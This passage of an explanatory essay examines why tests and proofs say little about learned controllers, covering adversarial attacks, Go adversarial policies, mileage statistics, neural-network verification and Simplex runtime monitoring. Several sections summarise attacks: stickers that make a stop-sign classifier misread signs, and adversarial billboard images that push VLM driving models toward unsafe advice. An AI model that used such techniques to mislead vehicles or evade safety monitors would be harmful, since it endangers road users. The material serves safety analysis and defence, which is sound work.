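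The training formula suggests why a robust model may still not judge as people do. Training rewards the right answer on each training picture and on everything within a small distance of it. Two photographs of different things usually differ by far more than 4 or 8 steps at a great many pixels, so training leaves most of the space between a photograph of a lion and one of a race car unconstrained. The network's answers there still depend on its inductive bias. A network could be perfectly robust around every photograph in the training distribution and still divide the rest of that space quite differently from people.

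Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what pictures of each category look like and choose the category that best accounts for a given picture. This gives the network something to learn about pictures far from any decision boundary. They cite work from 2024 in which such classifiers, built from text-to-image models, relied on shape much as people do and made errors like theirs. Nobody has tested whether such classifiers would do better on controversial stimuli at the scale of ImageNet.

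The evidence therefore suggests that robustness and human-like judgement overlap but are not the same. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that people ignore, so its remaining errors start to make sense to us, but it doesn't teach the network where people draw the line between categories. It is less clear whether human-like judgement would guarantee robustness. A model that judged every picture exactly as a person does would be only as robust as that person, and we don't know how robust people are.

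## Why does passing tests say less about a learned controller than about a person?

A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and then lets them drive for decades. The test doesn't include a flooded underpass, a loose horse or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. We accept the result anyway, but our reason for doing so may not carry over to learned controllers. The argument goes like this:

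1. A short test tells us a lot about a person because we can assume that the candidate will handle untested situations roughly as other people do.
2. Learned controllers do not extend what they have learned in the way people do.
3. So a controller's test results support fewer conclusions about situations outside the test.

### What an examiner can take for granted

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that driving tests for people barely test common sense or the handling of novel situations. Licensing covers these indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and the examiner's brief look at how the candidate behaves. Even a twelve-year-old who drives perfectly can't get a licence, which suggests that the road test doesn't measure everything that matters. Society accepts this indirect evidence because it has long experience of how human abilities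 develop, and because drivers must carry insurance. No test alone can give the same assurance about a self-driving car's judgement.

In effect, a driving test only has to show that the candidate belongs to a group whose record we already know. That record covers trillions of miles and includes many encounters with floods and loose horses.

The argument depends only on people being predictable. Different people tend to make the same mistakes, so insurers can price the risk of a 17-year-old, and road engineers can put a warning sign before a bend that drivers often misjudge. People still fail in rare situations, such as when they brake too hard on ice. New drivers also crash more often than experienced ones who passed the same test, so a licence is poor proof that someone drives safely. But a controller could crash less often than people overall and still be harder to predict in a situation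 that nobody has tested.

Conventional software doesn't resemble a person either, but engineers can review its code as well as test it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the example of automatic braking. In conventional software, a designer decides how the brakes should respond to each combination of radar signal and speed. The designer of a learned system makes no such explicit decisions, and the system's response to a new input emerges only in use, after testing and certification.

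### How a weak player beats a Go champion

Go, a board game in which players surround and capture each other's stones, gives an unusually clear example of a test result that doesn't generalise. A person who beats the best professionals will surely beat an amateur. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, played far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to amateurs.

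The opponent won by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. Searching further ahead only partly protected KataGo. It still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker no longer won any games. After more training of its own, that attacker won up to 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. Another attacker won 56% of games against KataGo's strongest network of May 2024, which had trained on more of these positions.

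The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation, beat it in 81% of games, though it did less well when the defender searched further. The researchers also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that too, so the weakness doesn't come from the convolutional design.

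The networks learned to handle the rings they had practised on, then lost to slightly different ones. People find these variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against. A person who has understood why one ring is in danger can apply the same idea to the next.

KataGo's opponent had practised against a copy of it, an advantage nobody has ever had against a human champion. People might have comparable blind spots that nobody can search for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, also raises this possibility. But the opponent's strategy fails against amateurs who have had no special preparation, and a novice can learn the defence from a simple explanation.

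### Road signs in the laboratory and on real cars

Driving differs from Go in that an attacker would have to alter something a camera sees from changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. People can see the stickers and still read "STOP", but their classifier, which had scored 91% on its test set, misread the sign in all of the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

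The researchers had built that classifier themselves, so the result didn't show that any car on sale had the same weakness. Schneier (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, quotes security researchers who misled a Tesla into the oncoming lane with minor changes to the road, though their result covers only one make of car.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Each attack was meant to hide a stop sign or a speed limit sign from the car. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the attacks worked an average of 51.6% of the time on unfamiliar models.

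This is good evidence that laboratory attacks exaggerate the danger to commercial cars, at least from attacks made without access to the car's software. But the laboratory figures did not indicate which car would fail, or that it would fail in every run. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car model, and in the original papers each had transferred to other models less than half the time.

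### When one output changes the next input

In a closed loop, one mistake can lead to the next, which researchers call compounding error. If a steering error turns a car travelling at 30 metres per second one degree off course, the car drifts sideways by about half a metre every second and is about a metre from the centre of its lane after two seconds. If the controller learned by copying careful drivers, its training data has few examples of the road from that position, so its next output is less reliable and may take the car further off course.

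A little arithmetic shows how much it can matter. Let a controller make T decisions, each with a small probability ε of an error while the car is in familiar states. If errors had no lasting effect, the expected number of bad decisions would be εT. In the worst case, the first error takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is bad too. An error halfway through then spoils half the drive, and the expected number of bad decisions is about

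εT² / 2

With ten decisions a second for one minute, T is 600. If ε is one in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes is 0.06 without compounding and about 18 with it. A test on separate recorded frames would give the same accuracy in both cases.

Feedback can also correct mistakes. If the car drifts to the left, the next picture shows the drift, and a controller that has learned to steer back will do so. Engineers therefore train controllers on recoveries as well as on good driving.

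Other parts of the car can make single errors harmless. In Wang and colleagues' tests, three of the four car models kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If the car has ten chances to detect it and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working each time, the attack succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. If the chance is 50% each time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. However, memory makes a fake sign more dangerous, because the car only has to detect it once.

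Some attacks do last. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) tested three driving models that take camera images and recommend an action in words. In one simulated scene, the car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and an advertising panel on a bus shelter displayed an adversarial image. In the other, a roadside billboard displayed an adversarial image meant to make the models recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

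| Model | Unsafe advice, normal scene | Unsafe advice, adversarial image | Frames mentioning the pedestrian, normal | Frames mentioning the pedestrian, adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The unsafe advice typically lasted for six to eight consecutive frames. The frames were half a second apart, so the advice lasted three seconds or more, long enough for a car at 30 km/h to travel at least 25 metres. Requiring several frames to agree before the car acts would not have helped much. But Fernandez and colleagues counted recommendations rather than crashes, and a separate emergency brake might still have stopped the car.

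*Off the Rails* (2026) comes closer to measuring crashes. It used recorded drives to test four models that plan a car's path from camera images. On one drive, an adversarial patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of the models and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These figures are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may represent only a few extra collisions. A randomly textured patch left the collision rates unchanged, so testers who tried only random patterns would have wrongly concluded that odd-looking patches did not matter.

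Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*. They altered driving videos and changed three models' answers in 46% to 97% of cases, but they compared the answers by how many words they shared, so a harmless rewording could count as a success.

### How many miles without a crash?

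Judging a controller by its driving record alone is difficult because it takes so much driving. With a long enough record, perhaps we could judge it by results, as we do a new drug or a new type of tyre, without knowing how it generalises.

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, we can rule out with 95% confidence any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

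(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. For very small n the approximation breaks down, and the exact formula is needed. In the car tests, an attack that failed in all three runs could still have a success rate of 63%.

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) calculates how far a self-driving car would have to drive without a crash that kills or critically injures someone to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation uses crash data from New York.

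| Confidence | Miles without a critical crash |
|---|---|
| 60% | 122.8 million |
| 90% | 308.5 million |
| 95% | 401.4 million |
| 99% | 617.1 million |

By these figures, human drivers have about one such crash per 134 million miles. A controller with the same rate would have only a 5% chance of completing the 401.4 million miles without a critical crash. Even one ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. If testers allow for one crash, the required distance rises to about 636 million miles.

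Aviation sets a much stricter target for large airliners of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Aircraft engineers instead combine parts whose failures are independent. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and either can fly the aircraft alone, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Testing each channel to the level of one failure in 100,000 hours takes only 300,000 hours. But two neural networks may not fail independently, since adversarial examples that fool one often fool the other.

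### What the miles leave out

The 3/n rule covers only the conditions that the testers sampled, so a correct test result can miss a high crash rate in other conditions. Suppose a controller completes its 401.4 million miles without a critical crash, but one mile in a thousand in service involves a situation missing from the test. If the controller has a critical crash every 10,000 miles in that situation, it has one every 10 million miles overall, about 13 times the human rate.

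When a test leaves out a situation, we can use what we know about other people to predict how a human driver would handle it. We need some other reason to expect a learned controller to behave well there. General theorems about learning don't provide one. According to *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, their guarantees mostly assume independent examples from a single source and still need impractically large samples. A mathematical proof about a particular controller can cover inputs that nobody has sampled, but only under stated assumptions about its surroundings.

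Koopman and Wagner call their test distances optimistic, partly because they assume that crashes occur independently. Human drivers share some habits, but every car in a fleet may run the same software with the same weights. When a power cut darkens a city's traffic lights, all of those cars face the same unfamiliar situation at once, and if one handles it badly, the others probably will too.

### Does a fleet's experience make up for this?

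The best argument against this conclusion is that a fleet encounters far more situations than any person. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. Two thousand robotaxis that each drive 150 miles a day cover that distance in less than three days, and would reach 401 million miles in under four years. The fleet routinely encounters situations that a single driver rarely does, so fewer of them remain untested.

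The researchers Sivak and Schoettle argued that a teenager who practises in good conditions gets better at driving in bad ones, while a driverless car has to wait for a software upgrade (reported in Fortune, 2015). The article added that machine learning might change this. An upgrade can also use one car's mistake to improve the whole fleet, whereas a teenager who skids on ice improves only their own driving.

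Both points are valid but limited, and for common situations a large fleet's record is probably better evidence than any driving test. But an upgrade also produces a new controller, and the old miles are evidence about it only if we assume that it behaves like its predecessor in the situations that matter. The Go results also suggest that correcting known failures may not prevent new ones.

Simulation can make testing quicker. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose a licensing test for self-driving cars, with 14 standard scenarios, and a statistical test in simulated traffic. The statistical test makes dangerous events more frequent than they are on real roads, then corrects for this. For example, if dangerous lane changes are 1,000 times as common in the simulator, each crash they cause counts as one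 thousandth of a crash.

They tried both tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system. It passed six or eight of the 14 scenarios (the paper gives both figures) and crashed about once every 332 miles in simulated traffic, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The statistical test showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. So testing can find failures that nobody had thought to look for. However, the correction works only for events that the simulator can produce, so making rare events more common will not add flooded underpasses to a simulator that has none.

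### Do unfamiliar scenes cause the crashes?

Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that over 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If poor generalisation were the main danger on the road, we might expect most crashes to happen in strange situations. Liu and colleagues conclude that testers should check basic competence and not concentrate on extreme cases.

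That is sensible advice, but the figure does not show that unfamiliar scenes are safe, because most driving is ordinary. If 98% of miles were ordinary and 90% of crashes happened on them, the other 2% would still have more than five times the crash rate of ordinary miles. Comparing the actual rates would require knowing how much of the driving in the study took place in unusual conditions.

A few crashes clearly involved strange situations. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, dragging them about 20 feet. A human driver who knew that someone was under the car would not have moved it. But we can't tell from one crash how common such failures are, and people can also respond badly to strange situations, as the other car's driver did by fleeing the scene.

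People decided which crash scenes were "unusual", but a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be unlike anything in a controller's training data. For example, Eykholt and colleagues' classifier misclassified a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which would look ordinary to a driver. To find out how many crashes come from poor generalisation, researchers would have to measure how far each scene lay from the controller's training data, on safe trips as well as those that ended in a crash.

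## What can a mathematical proof guarantee about a learned controller?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tested. According to *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a theorem about such a system has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". A verified system can therefore still fail if the assumptions are false in the real world, or if it meets the requirements but does something nobody wants. In the survey's example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.

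### Proving a limit on a steering command

Consider a tiny controller with two ReLU units. It turns two sensor readings, a and b, into a steering command u:

u = relu(a + b) − relu(a − b)

Here relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The reading a lies between 0 and 1, and b lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the steering motor is safe only if u never exceeds 1.2. Testing a few thousand pairs of readings would find no violation, but there are infinitely many pairs.

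The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step of the calculation. Both a + b and a − b lie between −0.5 and 1.5, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1.5. The difference between the two outputs therefore lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.2.

The intervals are loose because we computed them as if the two units were unrelated. For u to reach 1.5, b would have to be 0.5, and a would have to be 1 for the first unit but no more than 0.5 for the second. We can avoid this by splitting the problem into cases by which units are active, and keeping the constraints on a and b that define each case.

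| Active units | u equals | Constraint | Range of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2b | b lies between −a and a | −1 to 1 |
| First only | a + b | a is at most b | 0 to 1 |
| Second only | b − a | a is at most −b | −1 to 0 |
| Neither | – | impossible, because the two sums add up to 2a, which is never negative | – |

The true range is −1 to 1, so the limit of 1.2 holds. We need the constraints to prove this, because without the condition in the second row that a is at most b, a + b could reach 1.5 again.

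Two units give at most four cases, but 300 units could give up to 2^300, or about 10^90. Practical tools therefore begin with something between intervals and a full case split. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how their tool encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input y lies between −0.5 and 1.5, its output is at most 0.75y + 0.375 and at least αy, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

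u ≤ 0.75(a + b) + 0.375 − α(a − b)

With α = 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 1.25, which is still too large to prove the limit. With α = 0.75, the a terms cancel and the bound is 1.5b + 0.375, which is at most 1.125. This proves the limit without splitting into cases. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to the search for good slopes such as this one.

A limit of 1.1 also holds, but no choice of α proves it. The tool would split the set of inputs, for example at b = 0. For positive b, the first unit is always active, and the bound falls to (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at most 1. For negative b, the bound is at most 1/3. Repeatedly computing bounds and splitting the unsettled parts is called branch and bound.

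How engineers write a formula can determine whether a proof succeeds. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, needed to show that a quantity is never positive. Interval arithmetic bounded it between −5.75 and 1.5 with one version of the formula, and between −5 and 0 with another. The two versions are algebraically equal, but the first repeats variables more often, and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as independent.

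### Complete and incomplete methods

A complete method eventually either proves the requirement or finds a counterexample. An incomplete method may return "unknown", as intervals do for the limit of 1.2. Neither should declare a false requirement proved.

Complete methods can take a very long time. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Li and colleagues' tool therefore tries the faster steps first. It runs an adversarial attack to look for a counterexample, then makes one pass with linear bounds, and uses branch and bound only if both are inconclusive. A complete method that reaches its time limit also returns "unknown".

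### Proofs by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network, so it also works on networks too large for bound propagation. It adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of a picture, classifies many noisy copies, and gives the most common answer. Suppose the network gives the top class for a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other class for more than a share p_B. Then no change to the picture with a total length below

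R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the most common answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in Gilmer and colleagues' theorem about spheres. The formula works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the shares cannot change by more than a known amount.

Nobody can classify every noisy copy, so p_A has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 1,000 copies all get the same answer. By the 3/n rule, p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so p_B is at most 0.003. The radius R is then 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 3 brightness steps per colour value if the change is spread evenly. If 100,000 copies all got the same answer, R would rise only to about 1.0.

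The guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, not the original network, and it holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The vote also takes a lot of computation. A controller that acts ten times a second and uses 1,000 copies for each action would have to run its network 10,000 times a second.

### From the network to the vehicle

A limit on a steering command does not show that a car stays on the road. That depends on how the car responds to the command and what the controller does next. To cover the closed loop, engineers combine the controller π with a model f of the vehicle. If x_t is the state at step t, such as position and speed, then

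x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t))

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach at the next step, then repeats:

X_{t+1} contains f(x, π(x)) for every x in X_t

If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the controller is safe for that many steps, provided that the analysis also covers the moments between steps. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extend this guarantee to all future time. If the next set lies entirely within the current one, the system can never leave the current set.

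The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each step. Suppose a controller removes half of a car's offset x from the lane centre at each step, so the next offset is x − 0.5x. A car that starts within a metre of the centre is within a millimetre of it after ten steps. If interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of x as unrelated, it gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 metres after one step and about −58 to 58 metres after ten. A proof can therefore fail even when the controller is safe. Kresse and colleagues add that no algorithm can compute the exact sets for every system that mixes continuous motion with sudden switches.

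A different approach avoids following the system step by step. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from its target state x*, much as energy measures how far a swinging pendulum is from rest. If V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, the system must approach the target:

V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x)

For the lane-keeping example, V = x² works. Halving x divides V by four, so κ is 0.75.

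This argument holds only in a region that the system cannot leave. Li and colleagues' tool works on boxes, in which each variable has a lowest and a highest value, but the region is usually another shape. They therefore require that, for every state in the box, either V is at least some level ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. If the system starts in the box with V below ρ, V stays below ρ and the system converges.

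A barrier function h is used to prove safety instead of convergence. It is zero or positive on safe states, and the condition limits how fast it may fall as the system approaches the edge of the safe set:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh, for some γ > 0

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop. Let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, and let γ be 0.5 per second. At this speed, the condition requires no braking at 65 metres from the obstacle, at least 4 m/s² at 45 metres, and the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres, where h reaches zero. A controller that meets the condition in every safe state always leaves the car enough room to stop.

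The theorem assumes that the brakes work as modelled. On ice that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the same car needs 100 metres to stop, and a controller that starts braking at 45 metres will crash even though the proof is correct.

### Training a controller together with its proof

Many trained controllers are hard to verify even when they behave well, so researchers increasingly train the controller together with the function that certifies it. The older method is to search for states that violate the condition that function must satisfy, add them to the training examples and retrain. Li and colleagues point out that this usually needs a carefully chosen starting point and may still produce a network that is hard to verify.

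Certified training makes the bound part of the training objective. The trainer divides the states into boxes and computes a guaranteed lower bound on how well the condition holds in each one. A negative bound counts as an error, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. If a box's bound stays negative, the trainer splits the box. For a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) moving in two dimensions, verifying a network trained this way took a fifth as long as verifying one trained on violations.

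Harapanahalli and colleagues used a similar method on a quadrotor model with ten state variables. They trained the controller with a function that measures the distance between two states, and required this distance to shrink exponentially between any two flights. Checking this condition directly over a region would have meant testing more than 10^30 extreme cases. A theorem about matrices reduced this to 1,024, and training took less than ten minutes. The guarantee applies while the flights stay inside the verified region, which the condition alone does not ensure.

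Kresse and colleagues instead repair controllers that fail verification. A crash may result from a mistake made many steps earlier, such as letting a car go too fast to stop in time, so their method works backwards from the failure to the last point where a different action could still be proved safe. Retraining the whole network can introduce new failures, so the method changes the action only in the small regions of state space that need it. It then repeats the verification, a check that was not made on the repairs to the Go programs. The method repaired controllers for three simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control.

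Image classifiers lose a great deal of accuracy when they are trained to be provably robust. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list recent networks from certified training in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. At a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network with the highest provable accuracy classifies 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier can prove that 35.5% stay correct under every allowed change. Adversarial training has reached 75.0% at the same budget, but that figure is measured rather than proved.

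### Collision advice for aircraft

The best-known test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The benchmark version has 45 small networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing two aircraft, such as the distance between them and their speeds, and scores five options for advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

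Engineers can write requirements for these networks in terms of the inputs. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". Such a requirement covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in a stated range, so it applies to encounters nobody has simulated.

Researchers check ten of these requirements, some of them on all 45 networks, which makes 186 separate problems. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the requirement in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. A simple incomplete tool, which combined an attack with linear bounds and never split the problem into smaller ones, solved only half.

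Each of these results concerns a single piece of advice. The network gives new advice as the aircraft move, so a counterexample need not lead to a collision. The 139 proofs also do not show that two aircraft will stay apart. Tran and Xiang explain that requirements for a network alone concern its outputs, while requirements for a whole control system concern the state of the vehicle. Proving a system requirement for ACAS Xu would also require a model of how both aircraft fly.

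### What the tools could prove in 2026

ACAS Xu is one of the easier tasks in the annual competition. Li and colleagues' tool won in 2026, settling 94% of the questions in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). The table shows its results on some of the tasks. "Parameters" are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights.

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
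| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ImageNet pictures, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small ImageNet pictures, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

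The percentages do not measure how often verification works in general, because the people who set the tasks chose the questions and time limits. For several of the image tasks, they removed questions that a simple method could settle.

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to prove things about it. The tool handled VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left unsettled more than a third of the questions about two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. One reason is that some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only a few pixels, so few of the network's units can switch on or off. Transformers also use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but some of these may be wrong. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks, and a tool that wrongly declared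 everything proved would probably go undetected on this one, because the team behind the winning tool, which set the task, had removed nearly all questions with counterexamples.

The traffic sign results are the most relevant to driving and the least encouraging. The networks use simplified weights that suit small onboard computers, and the tests allow changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps. No tool proved that any sign would keep its label under these changes, and the winning tool found a successful attack in 36 of 45 cases.

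For control tasks with a few inputs, the tools can settle questions about the whole closed loop. The safety-certificate task covers every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions, and the tool settled all 12 questions. It also settled all 80 questions in a task about the stability of a quadrotor. But the quadrotor in that task is a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of flight. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and someone still has to bound the difference between the approximation and a real drone.

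The verifier can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect answer from the winning tool, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from a new entrant, which had a bug in its counterexample reporting. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. In the long run, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such checks are becoming more important as AI writes verification software. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it had no incorrect answers in the main track.

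### "Brake for a pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

A requirement for ACAS Xu is a statement about five numbers with known meanings. A requirement for a camera-based controller would be something like "if the picture shows a pedestrian in the car's path, brake". To prove that the controller meets it, a verifier would need a mathematical description of every such picture. Nobody has this description, and engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians because they can't write down exactly which combinations of pixel values show one.

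Researchers usually prove something much narrower. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same for every picture within a perturbation budget of the original. One such proof covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but to a person they are all the same photograph. Even ten thousand of these proofs cover only ten thousand scenes, and none applies to a new photograph of a different street.

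If the verifier were fast enough, an engineer could run it on each new picture as the car drives. That would show whether the network's answer is stable, but not whether it is right. The original proofs cover correctness only because a person had labeled the pictures. A network that confidently labels a patch of static "frog" may give every picture within the budget the same label, and the verifier would then certify that wrong answer as stable.

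### Attempts to describe what a camera sees

Several tasks in the competition try to describe more realistic changes. One uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of rooms to calculate how each pixel could change when a robot's camera moves. The winning tool settled 99 of the 100 questions, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The verifier also receives only a lowest and highest value for each pixel, so it has to cover combinations of values that no camera movement would produce, and a counterexample may be a picture that the robot could never see.

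A more ambitious approach puts a second network in front of the controller, a generator trained to turn a few numbers into a realistic picture. In a task about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The controller receives the generated picture and steers. The verifier treats the two networks as one function with four inputs, so a requirement can refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixels. Here the requirement is that the controller's output stays close to a simple linear formula in each region of positions. Several tools settled all 60 questions, with 59 proofs.

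This is an advance because the proofs cover large changes in what the camera sees. But they apply only to pictures that the generator can produce. Two numbers for the surroundings cannot represent every shadow, puddle and parked vehicle, and if the generator's training pictures contained no fire engine on the taxiway, it probably won't produce one. The generator is also a learned function, so we again have to ask what it does beyond its examples.

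Even on a familiar taxiway, a real photograph will almost never match a generated picture exactly, and the controller may respond differently to two pictures that look identical. To extend the proof to real photographs, engineers would have to know how much a photograph can differ from the nearest generated picture, then prove that the controller tolerates every change up to that size.

In a related task, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the two distances match. The winning tool proved that they match for 8 of 21 questions and found counterexamples for 12. A proof shows only that the two learned networks agree, and both could be wrong about what a vehicle at 20 metres looks like.

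### Proving the controller and testing the camera

Many vehicles avoid part of the problem by dividing the work. One system turns camera images into physical quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian or the car's offset from the lane centre, and a controller acts on those quantities. Engineers can then write requirements for the controller as they do for ACAS Xu. The 2015 survey suggests a similar division, in which engineers prove that a system acts correctly given what it knows and leave out the problem of modelling the real environment.

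The proof can also allow for errors in those quantities. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition for systems with disturbances of limited size. For example, the controller that removes half of the car's offset at each step might rely on a measured offset that is wrong by up to 0.2 metres. The next offset is then at most half the current one plus 0.1 metres, so the car settles to within about 0.2 metres of the lane centre. This holds for every sequence of errors within the limit.

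The theorem now depends on the camera system's error staying within 0.2 metres. If the system misidentifies an old roadworks line as the edge of the lane and is wrong by 2 metres, the guarantee no longer applies. To prove that such an error cannot happen, engineers would again need a definition of a lane in pixels. Without one, they have to estimate the limit by testing, and the estimate covers only the kinds of scene they sample.

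## How can a controller be certified if its response to new inputs cannot be trusted?

Engineers can design a vehicle so that its safety does not depend on the learned controller. They restrict the conditions in which the controller may operate, monitor for inputs unlike its training data, and keep a simpler, proven controller ready to take over. An authority can then certify the vehicle on evidence about those safeguards, even if nobody can predict what the learned controller will do.

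### A shuttle with two controllers

Engineers call this use of two controllers the Simplex architecture, or more generally runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

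For example, a shuttle might travel at 10 m/s along a guideway that people sometimes cross on foot. A learned controller sets the speed from camera images and slows the shuttle early for people who look likely to cross. The fallback can only brake, at 5 m/s², and its brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage. Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor reads the distance to the nearest object on the guideway from a laser scanner, whose readings may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres.

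The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still stop the shuttle. It therefore assumes that the learned controller will do the worst thing possible before the next check, which is to accelerate at the motor's limit of 2 m/s²:

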